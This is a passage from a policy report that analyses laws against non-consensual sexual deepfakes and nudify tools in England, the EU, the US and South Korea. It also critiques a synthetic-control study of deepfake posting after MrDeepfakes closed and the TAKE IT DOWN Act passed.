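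A fall in clicks would not prove that fewer people made images, because someone could switch to another search engine or go straight to an app he already knows. Warnings in search results would also miss most visits to the busiest nudify sites, since only about a quarter come from search engines. But newcomers probably rely on search more than regular customers do, and newcomers are the most likely to change their minds.

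A warning of prosecution could also lose its effect. If it says the police will find users but the true risk is one in 1,000, regular users will soon discover that nothing happens. A message naming the offence and its maximum penalty would be accurate, and it might still embarrass someone who had told himself he was only playing with an app.

### Reasons to punish makers even without deterrence

Many supporters of image offences defend them mainly on grounds other than deterrence. Fedorczyk argues that criminalising an act also communicates that it is wrong and can change people's attitudes over time. She draws on the legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, who describe making these images as a "new voyeurism". Secretly filming a woman undressing is a crime in most countries even if the man never shows anyone the recording. On this view, generating a naked picture of her should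 be a crime too.

Attitudes seem to need changing, since a quarter of the people in the British police survey did not object to sexual deepfakes. If a law changed some of their minds, fewer of a maker's friends would admire what he did, and exposure would do him more harm. That would strengthen deterrence indirectly, though it could take years, and the law's effect would be hard to distinguish from other changes in opinion.

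A making offence also lets police act before anyone shares the image. Jones describes women who reported threats to share their intimate pictures, only for officers to tell them that nothing could happen until the pictures were online. With a making offence, officers who find a fake on a man's phone can investigate it as a crime in itself. After a conviction, the court can take away the image and anything that contains it, such as a phone or hard drive, according to the explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The offender would also lose any models stored on the device, though he could download many of them again.

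Criminalising the images can also put more pressure on companies. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) sets out the British government's plan to make creating and requesting these images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Platforms would then have to take active steps to prevent users from encountering the illegal content. Even if few people are prosecuted, the offences could still matter if they change what large websites allow.

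Legal action can benefit victims even if it deters nobody. A conviction is official recognition that someone wronged them. The woman whose photograph Yeates altered confronted him in court, and he apologised. Some countries also offer civil remedies, including compensation and orders to remove the material.

The expressive argument, however, depends on enforcement almost as much as the deterrence argument does. If police ignore the offence, people may receive the opposite message to the one Parliament intended. One woman told #NotYourPorn that to the police "it wasn't a priority, it wasn't even a crime". Of the people in its survey who had gone to the police, 48% would not report such abuse again. Only 15% said the police had taken steps to get their images removed. If victims stop reporting, the law cannot give them much recognition or redress, and makers have less to fear.

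### Anonymous makers, private images and children

Image offences work best when the victim knows that the image exists and can guess who made it. *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), a contributor's article for IBTimes UK, reports that several police investigations of images made with Grok had stalled because investigators could not identify the suspects, get information from X or pursue people overseas. The article relies on earlier reporting and does not support an estimate of how often this happens. But it shows that police may fail to identify a suspect even when the image was made with a service run by one large company, which should hold some data about its users.

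Deterrence is likely to be harder still on anonymous forums, which is one reason Medeiros and colleagues' claim about targeting tools is attractive. But anonymity is a poor reason to give up on image offences, because many victims know the person responsible. Most requests on the 4chan board that Cui, Wu and Zhang studied were for images of private individuals. Someone who asks for a fake of a former colleague needs a photograph of her, and if that photograph came from an account only her friends could see, she has a short list of suspects.

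Private creation is harder to deter, because nobody complains about an image that only its maker has seen. Police may find it while searching his phone for something else, but then his risk of being caught would depend mostly on his other crimes. The threat of punishment could still affect him if he overestimates that risk or prefers not to break the law. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* predicts that criminalising the making of images will reduce sharing, because there will be fewer images to share. That holds only if some people obey the law in private, and the article offers no data on whether they would.

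The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against an offence of simply making an intimate image without consent. Parliament rejected that advice, and Benn's argument that even an unshared image wrongs the person in it supports Parliament's choice. But if that wrong is the main reason for the offence, its supporters should not promise that the offence will greatly reduce the number of images that nobody else sees.

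In the United States, a ban on private possession might also face a constitutional challenge. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. A sexual deepfake does depict a real person, so the ruling does not settle whether Congress could copy South Korea's ban on possessing one, but lawmakers who tried would have to explain why that difference matters.

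Children are among the easiest makers to catch. In England a child can be guilty of a crime from the age of ten, so a 13-year-old who uses an app to undress a photograph of his teacher could commit the same offence as an adult. If the photograph is of a classmate, the far more severe law on child abuse images applies. Raising charge rates could therefore mean charging mainly schoolchildren who show images to their friends, while experienced makers on anonymous forums carry on.

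Prosecution could still be justified, because the teacher is no less a victim when the offender is young, and some pupils do this repeatedly after warnings. But for a first offence, quick school discipline is probably the better deterrent. A court might take a year or more, and by then much of the pupil's audience may have left the school. School discipline will only deter if the school takes the victim seriously and doesn't use discipline to keep the matter quiet.

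## Which laws reach the people who supply the tools, and what else do they catch?

Supplying a nudify app became a crime in England and Wales in June 2026, and an EU ban on such apps took effect that December. The EU ban also applies to general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, but the English offence deals better with adapters. Medeiros and colleagues want the law to cover asking for a tool as well, which neither law lists as an offence.

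### What the EU bans

The EU used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to add a ban to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without her explicit consent. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Medeiros and colleagues write that the EU deferred it to December 2027, but that date belongs to the AI Act's rules on certain high-risk systems.

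A nudify app is illegal because of its purpose, but an all-purpose image editor is illegal only if sexual images of real people are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The outcome must also be possible without significant technical modification of the system, so a provider isn't responsible if an expert rebuilds it to produce such images.

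The European Union regulation's introductory recitals list suitable measures for providers, such as removing explicit pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. The measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it. When users find a way around them, the provider has to respond. Many of the browser tools on Hugging Face would probably fall short, since Bouchaud and Semenzin found that only 3% of the popular ones checked their output for explicit content.

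An app designed to make sexual images of real people can stay on the market if it reliably collects proof of consent from the person depicted. Few nudify apps could stay in business under that requirement, because their customers mostly want images of people who have not consented.

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is someone who uses a system, and breaks the ban only by using it to make these images. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If Mark makes a fake of Julia at home, the EU ban probably doesn't apply to him, unless regulators decide that abusing someone cannot count as a personal activity. Prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law instead.

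The EU's directive on violence against women does not require countries to punish people for sharing fakes that only show someone naked, but the tool ban also covers nudity. In a country that does only what the directive requires, a company could be fined for an undressing app while a customer who posted the pictures it made committed no crime.

Fines can reach €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify company with sales of €5 million a year would therefore risk at most €350,000 for an infringement, or about 26 days' sales. If it expected to be caught only once every few years, it might treat the fine as a business expense. It should worry more about having to withdraw the app.

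### Is an adapter an "AI system"?

The ban applies to "AI systems" and does not mention adapters. According to the AI Act's original recitals, even a complete model is not an AI system until something more is added, such as a user interface. An adapter is further from being a system, since it does nothing without a base model. Someone who uploads an identity adapter for others to download is therefore probably not placing an AI system on the market.

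There is a case for reading the ban more broadly. Its recitals mention open-source releases and cleaning training data, which suggests that lawmakers expected it to affect people who release models. A narrow reading would also let suppliers escape the ban by distributing the parts separately. But a supplier facing a large fine could fairly object that the law never mentioned parts. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs responsible for the bill, described its target as "systems designed to strip clothes from photographs of real people", according to Tech Policy Press. That description fits a nudify app much better than a file of model weights.

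Haste may help explain the gap. The digital rights network EDRi complains in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban through in a package of other changes, although the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, and the final version would be a good place to clarify how the ban applies to adapters.

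The uncertainty matters less once someone puts the parts together. If a website loads Owen's adapter of Julia into a base model and lets visitors type requests, the site is offering an AI system, and its operator is the provider. An open-source licence does not exempt a banned system.

### The English offence

Parliament took a different approach in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images of a person, or in making them easier to create. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so an adapter can qualify even though it needs a base model to work. The Act received royal assent on April 29, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), and its offence on nudification tools has been in force since June 29.

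Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the supplier made or supplied the thing for that use. They don't have to prove what the supplier was thinking. If a man advertises an adapter called "Portrait 12" on a forum for sexual deepfakes, the innocent-sounding name won't protect him. If he uploads the same file to a general website and says nothing else about it, the case will be much harder to prove.

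The supplier has a defence, but he must prove that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. Even the supplier of a service for adult performers who want synthetic pictures of themselves may need this defence, because the definition of a generator does not depend on consent. One obvious step would be to check that each customer is the person in the uploaded photographs.

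The maximum sentence is three years, six times the maximum for making an image. Because the case can go to the Crown Court, the deadlines that restrict prosecutions for making an image do not apply. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that companies as well as individuals can commit the offence. Managers who agree to the crime or knowingly ignore it are also liable. This is useful against a nudify business that could close one company and open another.

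A website that stores other people's files is not guilty if it did not know that a file was a generator and removes it promptly on finding out. It is unclear how the Act applies to a chatbot that can edit pictures. A reasonable person would probably not think the company supplied it for making sexual deepfakes, unless the company advertised that feature or kept it after learning how people used it. Parliament separately gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots it does not yet cover, according to the UK Government's overarching factsheet.

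### Tools for making child abuse images

Section 72 of the same Act creates a stricter offence for tools that generate child abuse images. It covers possessing such a tool as well as making or supplying one, and the maximum sentence is five years. People have a defence if they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. The section was still not in force in August 2026, so it provides a model for drafting other laws but no evidence about deterrence.

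The government explains its reasons for the offence in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on child sexual abuse material. Offenders were training models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the models. One anonymous web page linked to models of 128 named victims. The models were legal, even though it was illegal to make, possess or share the images they produced. The government says the offence targets people who optimise a model for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

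The Act also extends the existing offence of possessing a manual on sexually abusing children to cover guides on generating abuse images. A separate offence applies to people who run or moderate a website in order to facilitate child sexual abuse. If lawmakers copied all of this for adults, the law would apply to nearly everyone in the forum Medeiros and colleagues studied who supplied a model, wrote a guide or kept the discussion going.

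Banning possession of these tools is harder to justify for images of adults than for child abuse images, because adults can consent to sexual images of themselves. A model optimised for child abuse images has almost no lawful use apart from testing, whereas a performer may want an adapter of her own body or license one to a studio. A ban would also criminalise people who downloaded a celebrity adapter for a harmless film poster, unless prosecutors had to prove a sexual purpose. The case is stronger for banning possession of an identity adapter *with intent* to make sexual images without consent. That would apply to a hobbyist who never shares his files, though police would still have to find them.

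### Minnesota and Australia

Minnesota was the first US state to ban nudification technology on websites and apps (Fortune, 2026). The law concerns the use of AI to turn a real person's picture into a sexual image (CBS News), and companies that break it face a "hefty fine" (MPR News, 2026). It passed by 197 votes to one and took effect on August 1, 2026.

xAI, which owns the chatbot Grok, sued days before that date. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then. This is some evidence that a legal threat can influence a large supplier, but we can infer little from it about anonymous suppliers, who have no American business to protect. And because the change is confined to one state, people elsewhere still have the same tool.

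US federal law has no comparable offence of supplying a tool. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing images and requires platforms to remove them, but it does not cover downloadable adapters, because they are not images. Australia's government announced in September 2025 that it planned to make technology companies responsible for blocking access to nudify apps. The duty would fall on companies that Australians already use, including the local branches of foreign ones, so it could work even if nobody could identify an app's owner.

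### One adapter in four legal systems

Suppose Owen trains an identity adapter on Julia's photographs and uploads it as "Portrait 12", with no mention of sex. He advertises the link on a forum for sexual deepfakes, where Rafael pays him €20 for access. Rafael follows Tessa's general guide to using adapters, which does not mention Julia or sexual images. A company stores the file and knows only its neutral name. In the table, all of them are assumed to live in the same place.

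| | England and Wales | EU ban | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, who supplies the adapter | Probably guilty, because of where he advertised it | Probably not covered, because an adapter alone is not clearly an AI system | No federal tool offence; Minnesota's ban is about websites and apps | Possibly an accessory if Rafael makes an image |
| Rafael, who pays for it | Buying is not listed, but he may have encouraged Owen's crime | Not covered | No federal offence until he publishes an image or threatens to | No image offence until he makes an image |
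| Tessa, who writes the guide | Probably not guilty | Not covered | Probably protected by the First Amendment | Probably not guilty |
| The host | Not guilty unless it learns what the file is and fails to remove it promptly | Probably not covered for storage alone | No federal duty to remove the adapter | Probably not liable without knowledge |

South Korea punishes more acts involving the image than the other three, but its 2024 amendments cover images, not the tools for making them. Prosecutors could charge Owen under the general rule against helping someone else commit a crime. Rafael would normally have to commit the crime, or at least attempt it, and prosecutors would need evidence that Owen knew what he was helping with. The same problem arises under the American law on aiding and abetting. In addition, making an image and keeping it private is not a federal crime, so Owen would not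 be assisting one.

None of these laws makes asking for a tool a separate offence. The English offence of requesting an image would apply to Rafael if he had asked Owen for a sexual picture of Julia, but not if he asked for a file that could produce many of them. However, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to intentionally encourage someone else's crime. Rafael's request might qualify if he commissioned the adapter for sexual use, because Owen would be committing a crime by supplying it. No reported case has tested this.

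Making it an explicit offence to solicit tools would clarify the law, but it might not achieve much, since few of the celebrity models on Civitai seem to have come from paid requests. Lawmakers would also need to limit the offence to requests with a sexual and non-consensual purpose, or they would criminalise someone who asks for an adapter of a politician to make a satirical cartoon.

Tessa's legal position depends heavily on what her guide contains. Suppose she had explained how to undress a colleague in a photo and linked to Owen's file. In England, her guide might count as electronic information that makes the images easier to create. In the United States, she could still invoke free speech, but might not succeed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the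 purposes of the case that it had intended to help criminals. A general guide written without that intention is much safer, even if most of its readers are on a deepfake forum.

### What should a prosecutor have to prove?

The outcomes for Owen and the host depend on what a prosecutor must prove about a supplier. Legislators can base the test on what he designed the tool for, what he knew, what he intended or what precautions he took, but each test fails in a different way.

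A rule about purpose works well against nudify apps, whose names and advertisements reveal what they are for. It works poorly if the supplier controls the evidence of purpose. Only about one in seven of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted carried the tag "sexy", so a rule based on that tag would not have applied to the rest. Enforcing such a rule would also lead many uploaders to stop using the tag. The English test is harder to avoid because a court can consider the forum, the price, the sample pictures and private messages as well as the label.

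It is reasonable to hold a host with hundreds of thousands of files liable only for those it knows about, but the host may then prefer not to look. If it loses its protection only when it finds a sexual adapter of Julia, employing moderators creates a legal risk that ignoring the problem does not. A law can reduce this incentive by also holding companies responsible for what they had good reason to suspect, as the offence on child abuse generators does for anyone who possesses or supplies one.

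Requiring proof of intent protects teachers, researchers and programmers who could foresee misuse of their work but did not want it. It would suit a law about written guides, because they usually have lawful readers too. But it would let Owen claim that he only meant to share a portrait. Prosecutors can infer intent from a supplier's messages if they can get them, but a supplier who never discusses his purpose leaves little evidence of it.

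A duty to take precautions is the only one of these rules that deals properly with a general image editor, because the editor's owner may dislike sexual deepfakes and still make them easy to produce. Deciding which precautions are reasonable is difficult. A company that runs its model on its own computers can block requests, look for repeated abuse and close accounts. A volunteer who releases model weights can do none of this afterwards, though he could have chosen different training data.

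The best arrangement would probably combine these rules. A business selling an undressing service could be guilty because of its evident purpose, and a general service could be fined for poor safeguards. Hosts could be liable for files they knew about or had good reason to suspect, while people who write guides could be prosecuted only if intent were proved. The English and EU laws together come close to this, but neither includes all of these rules.

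### Why a sexual identity adapter is the easier target

When an uploader describes an adapter as making explicit pictures of a named actress, the adapter depicts one identifiable person and the uploader has stated its purpose. General tools rarely have both features. A court can ask whether the actress agreed. If she did not, there is little lawful activity to protect, and removing the file barely affects other users.

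An image editor can put anyone in a bathing suit or remove a stain from a wedding photograph. Its owner cannot get consent from everyone who might appear in a picture before releasing the tool. Fontana and colleagues' figures for Grok imply that roughly 1,500 conversations ended in a sexualised image of a real person without consent. That is a serious number, but banning the service would also have stopped some 48,500 other conversations that produced an image. It makes more sense to require safeguards that target non-consensual sexualised images.

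If prosecutors concentrated on adapters for making sexual images of celebrities because those cases were easier, they could win many convictions without doing much for women like Julia.

### Erotic art and safety research

Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed used AI for lawful sexual content, often about invented characters. The EU ban does not cover much of this content. It excludes depictions of people who cannot be identified, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and material made with consent. It also allows partial nudity that shows no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An editing tool that only brightens an existing nude photograph is not covered, because it does not expose more of the body.

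Even with these exceptions, the law would still ban a realistic naked picture of a politician that its maker meant as satire, and a cautious company may block more than the law requires. The anime-style pictures of real people that one interviewee described would probably be exempt, although the people in them might object just as strongly. Benn's argument about consent supports the ban, but it would also count against that exemption, because a drawing can still be a sexual image of a particular woman.

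Researchers need some of these tools to study abuse or test safeguards. In England, anyone charged with the offence on nudification tools has a defence if they can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A university team that builds an adapter to train a detector would have a good case. A team that measures how realistic the pictures have become might be less sure, and researchers who have to prove their purpose may avoid the subject. The offence on child abuse generators has the same defence. The Act also allows ministers to authorise particular organisations to possess those generators for testing, which gives those organisations more certainty than the defence alone.

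The EU's approach is simpler for work on adult images because it bans releasing or using the systems but does not prevent providers from developing the technical capability. A company can therefore test an unsafe model internally before deciding whether to release it. An outside researcher who has to make realistic sexual images of a real person for a test would be wise to get that person's consent.

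### Free speech in the United States

In its lawsuit, xAI called Minnesota's law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression". This objection is serious because American courts are suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content, and a picture made with software can be speech just as a painting can. A company afraid of large fines might also block lawful nudes, medical pictures or political jokes.

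Minnesota replied that xAI had challenged the whole law before the state had enforced it. In such a challenge, a company must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), xAI effectively conceded that the law had many constitutional uses. A ban limited to non-consensual sexual images of real people is easier to defend on this point than a ban on image generators that can produce nudity.

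The September ruling did not settle whether the law restricts more speech than necessary, which is a separate question from whether its aim is legitimate. *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, reports that the judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it faced immediate, irreparable harm. The company had waited almost three months to sue, which weakened its claim of urgency. The judge also wrote that "the State has an interest in curbing the generation of those images", and that xAI did not dispute this, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), a statement by the Attorney General's Office.

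Laws about hosts and guides may face greater obstacles than laws about apps. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from most state-law claims over what their users upload, which could include an adapter. A written guide is also much closer to ordinary speech than a service that undresses a photograph for money. American lawmakers who followed Medeiros and colleagues' advice would therefore find it easiest to defend laws against sellers of nudify services, and hardest to defend laws against people who explain in general terms how image models work.

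### Open-source hosts and developers

The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that the EU ban could harm open-source AI. It argued that providers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems don't explicitly facilitate these images, should not be liable when someone else misuses the system or breaks its safeguards. The final text largely accepts this principle. Providers only have to take corrective steps that are reasonable for the particular system and the way it was released, so a volunteer who published model weights does not have to recall copies that other people have downloaded, which would be impossible.

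A host's burden depends on whether it must search for illegal files. Wagner and Cetinic counted 221,304 adapters on Civitai. If a moderator needed two minutes for each, checking them all would take one full-time employee about three and a half years, and checking only the 33,804 marked as imitating a real person would take about seven months. A company could manage the shorter task, but a small volunteer site could not. The English offence does not require either to search, since a host can wait until it learns about a particular file.

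Two minutes would often be too short to establish consent or to recognise an unknown woman from a neutral title. A host could instead refuse identity adapters unless the uploader shows that the person depicted agreed. That would shift most of the work to the uploader. It would also keep out many harmless models of film stars, which seems acceptable because few people have a pressing need to download an actress's likeness without her agreement.

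Kamachee and colleagues argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that a small number of openly released video models have become the main tools for making sexual deepfake videos. In their view, developers who release a capable base model without filtering its training data or adding other safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced. They similarly criticize platforms that distribute models without actively moderating them.

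The concentration they describe matches what Cui, Wu and Zhang found on 4chan, so a few developers' decisions could affect a large share of future videos. Someone can still retrain a filtered model on explicit pictures, but this takes skill, time and a collection of pictures, so the impulsive user is left with a model that does not do what he wants.

The reply becomes stronger once one skilled person has shared an adapter that restores what the developer removed, because everyone else then only needs to download it. The EU rule on "significant technical modification" matters here. If loading a stranger's adapter counts as significant, the developer is safe, even when such adapters are popular and easy to find. If it doesn't, a careful developer might be blamed for a file that appeared months after the model's release. It would be fairer to judge developers by the model they released and what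 they could foresee then, and to hold whoever shared the adapter responsible for it, but that only works if the ban applies to adapters.

A developer who publishes only weights could also argue that a model is not an AI system, for the same reason as Owen. Lawmakers who agree with Kamachee and colleagues should therefore name models and adapters explicitly.

### Spreading liability along the supply chain

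Ding and colleagues' list of 11 technologies that sustain these images suggests a wider policy that places duties on app stores, search engines, advertisers and payment companies as well as the tool's supplier. This makes practical sense because a nudify company abroad may ignore an English prosecutor, but it cannot easily operate without a way to reach customers and collect their money.

Making companies such as app stores and search engines criminally liable for every misuse would be unfair, because a search engine's operator, for example, does not know what every website does. It could also lead companies to drop lawful adult businesses. It makes more sense to match each company's duty to what it can see and control. An app store reviews the apps it sells, so it can reasonably be expected to reject one that advertises undressing people in photos. A company that only delivers web pages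 should act when it receives credible evidence that a site offers such a tool.

EU law already includes part of this approach. Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks their services create, as Tech Policy Press explains. On the day the tool ban took effect, the European Commission used these separate platform rules to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps. Google and Apple have offices and large turnover in Europe, so they are easier for regulators to reach than an app owner who may be untraceable in the Seychelles.

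Tool offences are still weakest against suppliers abroad. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU who place a system on its market, but a fine does little if nobody can identify the company or collect the money. The English offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, which would help with the busy nudify site that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found registered in England and Belize, at least until its owners dropped the English registration. Neither law is much of a threat to an anonymous foreigner who gives away adapters by torrent.

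## Did posting fall after the largest deepfake site closed and the US passed its law?

Posting did not fall on the three sites where researchers have measured it. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes, the largest open site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University report in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that people then posted more on other sites than their model predicted. It is much less clear that the law and the closure caused the increase. The study also can't show how people who make deepfakes would respond to a law that police enforce.

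### The site that closed

MrDeepfakes itself grew out of a Reddit ban. In February 2018, Reddit closed r/deepfakes, a community with more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of its members moved to MrDeepfakes, according to Ding and colleagues. The site had opened within about a week of the ban.

Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public pages in late 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. By then 1,880 users had uploaded about 43,000 videos, which visitors had watched more than 1.5 billion times. The site's rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, but 271 of the 1,942 people who appeared most often had far fewer followers than the rules required, or no online presence at all.

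People could also commission videos there, at an average advertised price of $87.50, and learn to make their own. The section on tools for making videos contained 57% of the forum's threads. The closure took away a place to learn as well as an audience. It ended little paid trade in tools, since Han and colleagues found only three paid requests for models.

The site's operators blamed the permanent withdrawal of an unnamed "critical service provider" and said they had lost too much data to continue, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). CBS News reported that it was unclear whether the closure was related to the Act. Bellingcat (2025), an investigative news organisation, suspected that the site closed because, shortly before, journalists had asked for comment from a man they had identified as a major figure behind it. If so, the fear of exposure mattered more than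 the Act.

### Predicting a year without the law or the closure

Counting posts before and after April 28 would not show much, because a whole website can become more or less popular for unrelated reasons. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used synthetic control. In this method, researchers look for a weighted mix of unaffected groups that closely tracked the affected group before an event, then use that mix to predict what would have happened without the event.

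On site A, a large forum for sexual material that the researchers do not name, the affected group was the subforum for deepfakes and other fakes. The comparison groups were the forum's other sections, such as those for webcam performers. If $Y_{j,t}$ is the number of posts in comparison section $j$ in week $t$, the predicted number of deepfake posts that week is

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j\,Y_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

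The researchers chose the weights $w_j$ to make the prediction as accurate as possible before April 28 and then kept them fixed. Suppose 70% of one section's posts plus 30% of another's had matched the number of posts in the deepfake subforum all winter. If those sections received 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week in June, the prediction for that week would be 1,300. If the deepfake subforum actually received 2,000, the gap would be 700.

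They repeated this for site B, an image board where users tag what they upload, and for 4chan's adult request board. The data ran from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. The president did not sign the Act until May 19, but he had already promised to, so the researchers treated the vote as the point when the law became almost certain.

| Site | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
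|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posts in the deepfake subforum | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| A | Newly active contributors there | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| B | Posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| B | Newly active contributors under that tag | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| B | Posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| B | Posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan | Posts on the request board | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

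Over 23 weeks, site A's gap adds up to about 17,000 posts, more than a fifth of everything people posted in that subforum during the study. The newly active contributors include anyone who had posted nothing for two months, so members who came back after a break count as well as newcomers.

The 4chan figure includes every reply, which makes it look much larger. The board averaged nearly 12 posts per thread, so if threads stayed the same length, 3,294 extra posts a week would mean about 280 extra threads. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, so around 240 of the extra threads would have started with such a request. Replies can contain further requests. Most requests in the sample seemed to be for deepfakes of private individuals, such as the requester's wife or a classmate.

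Site B provides the weakest evidence. Its "AI-generated" tag is for anything made with AI, which can include pictures of people who do not exist. The site had introduced the tag only recently, so some of the growth may have come from more users adopting it. The timing is also odd, because posts under the tag dipped slightly until mid-June before rising sharply. The "Fakes" tag, for pictures altered to look like someone else, is closer to what the Act prohibits, and posts under it did not change significantly.

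### Why 4chan's p-value could not fall below 0.1

To check whether gaps like these could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran a placebo test. They pretended that each comparison section in turn was the one affected on April 28, and predicted its posts from the others. They then divided the average squared error after that date by the average squared error before it. If a section carried on as normal, its ratio should be near one.

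For posts in site A's deepfake subforum, the ratio was 79. Its square root is about nine, so the typical error was about nine times as large after the vote as before. The ratio was the highest of the 27 sections in the test. If nothing special had happened to the deepfake subforum, it would have had a one in 27 chance of ranking first, which gives the p-value of 0.037. The "Fakes" tag on site B ranked 23rd out of 43, which is ordinary.

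The 4chan test included only ten boards, because the researchers had dropped those that were hard to predict. The request board ranked first, but it had a one in ten chance of doing so by luck, so no increase could have produced a p-value below 0.1. The researchers call the result significant because 0.1 is the lowest value possible. It does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 4chan result deserves less confidence than the one from site A.

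Coming first also shows only that something unusual happened to the deepfake section after the chosen date. It doesn't identify the cause.

### Did the law or the closure cause the increase?

The closure could not have started the rise on site A, because posts rose above the predicted level in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. The gap was apparent by mid-April. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to March 16, the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635, which suggests that the increase began closer to March than to the House vote.

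March 16 was the deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. The researchers think users may have been reacting to the British rules or anticipating the American law. Some users could have seen the American law coming because the Senate had already passed the bill, but hardly anyone could have foreseen that a service provider would abandon MrDeepfakes. It is also unclear why a coming law against publishing deepfakes would lead people to publish more of them. They may have been leaving other sites that seemed riskier, but the study did not track individuals across sites.

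Better tools are a simpler explanation for the growth in posts. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee et al., 2025) describes how communities for making these images formed within months of Stable Diffusion's release in 2022. A synthetic control removes the effect of anything that influences a whole website, such as a surge of visitors. But a better image generator would increase posts in the deepfake subforum and not in the section on webcam performers, so the estimate would wrongly count that growth as an effect of the law.

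Site A's deepfake subforum seems to have been growing quickly, since about 72% of the posts it had ever received fell within the study period. But its posts were below the predicted level in November and December, so steady improvement in the tools does not fully explain a sudden break in March, and something would have had to speed up that spring.

4chan was offline from April 14 to April 25 and came back three days before the House vote. People who wanted deepfakes may have returned sooner than other users, with a backlog of requests. That could explain a few busy weeks, but probably not an average of 3,294 extra posts over 23 weeks.

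The law may also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers real intimate pictures as well as fakes. Some of those sections, such as "homemade" and "voyeur" on site B, may contain pictures that people shared without consent. If the Act discouraged people from posting there, the prediction would be too low and the gap too large. This can't be the whole explanation on site A, where the number of deepfake posts itself went up.

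The biggest difficulty is that the law should reduce posting by making people fear prosecution, while the closure should increase it on other sites by sending MrDeepfakes' users there. If the closure brought 1,000 extra posts a week to site A and the law deterred 263 others, the researchers would see a gap of 737, the same as if the closure had brought 737 and the law had deterred none. In the same month Civitai banned models of real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports, so makers also lost a source of tools.

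Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects, but they also write that the Act "caused a significant increase" in posts on site B, a stronger claim than their method supports.

### Did deepfake posting grow overall?

The researchers also see "clear net growth", saying that each of the three sites had more posts and contributors in about a year than MrDeepfakes had in its seven-year lifetime. Their tables support this for site A, where 10,941 people wrote 75,297 posts, compared with 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes.

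The claim is weaker for the other sites. Site B had 43,981 posts tagged "AI-generated", fewer than MrDeepfakes had. It has more only if posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" are added, and that may count some posts more than once because a post can carry several tags. On 4chan, contributors are anonymous, so nobody can count them, and over 90% of the posts were replies.

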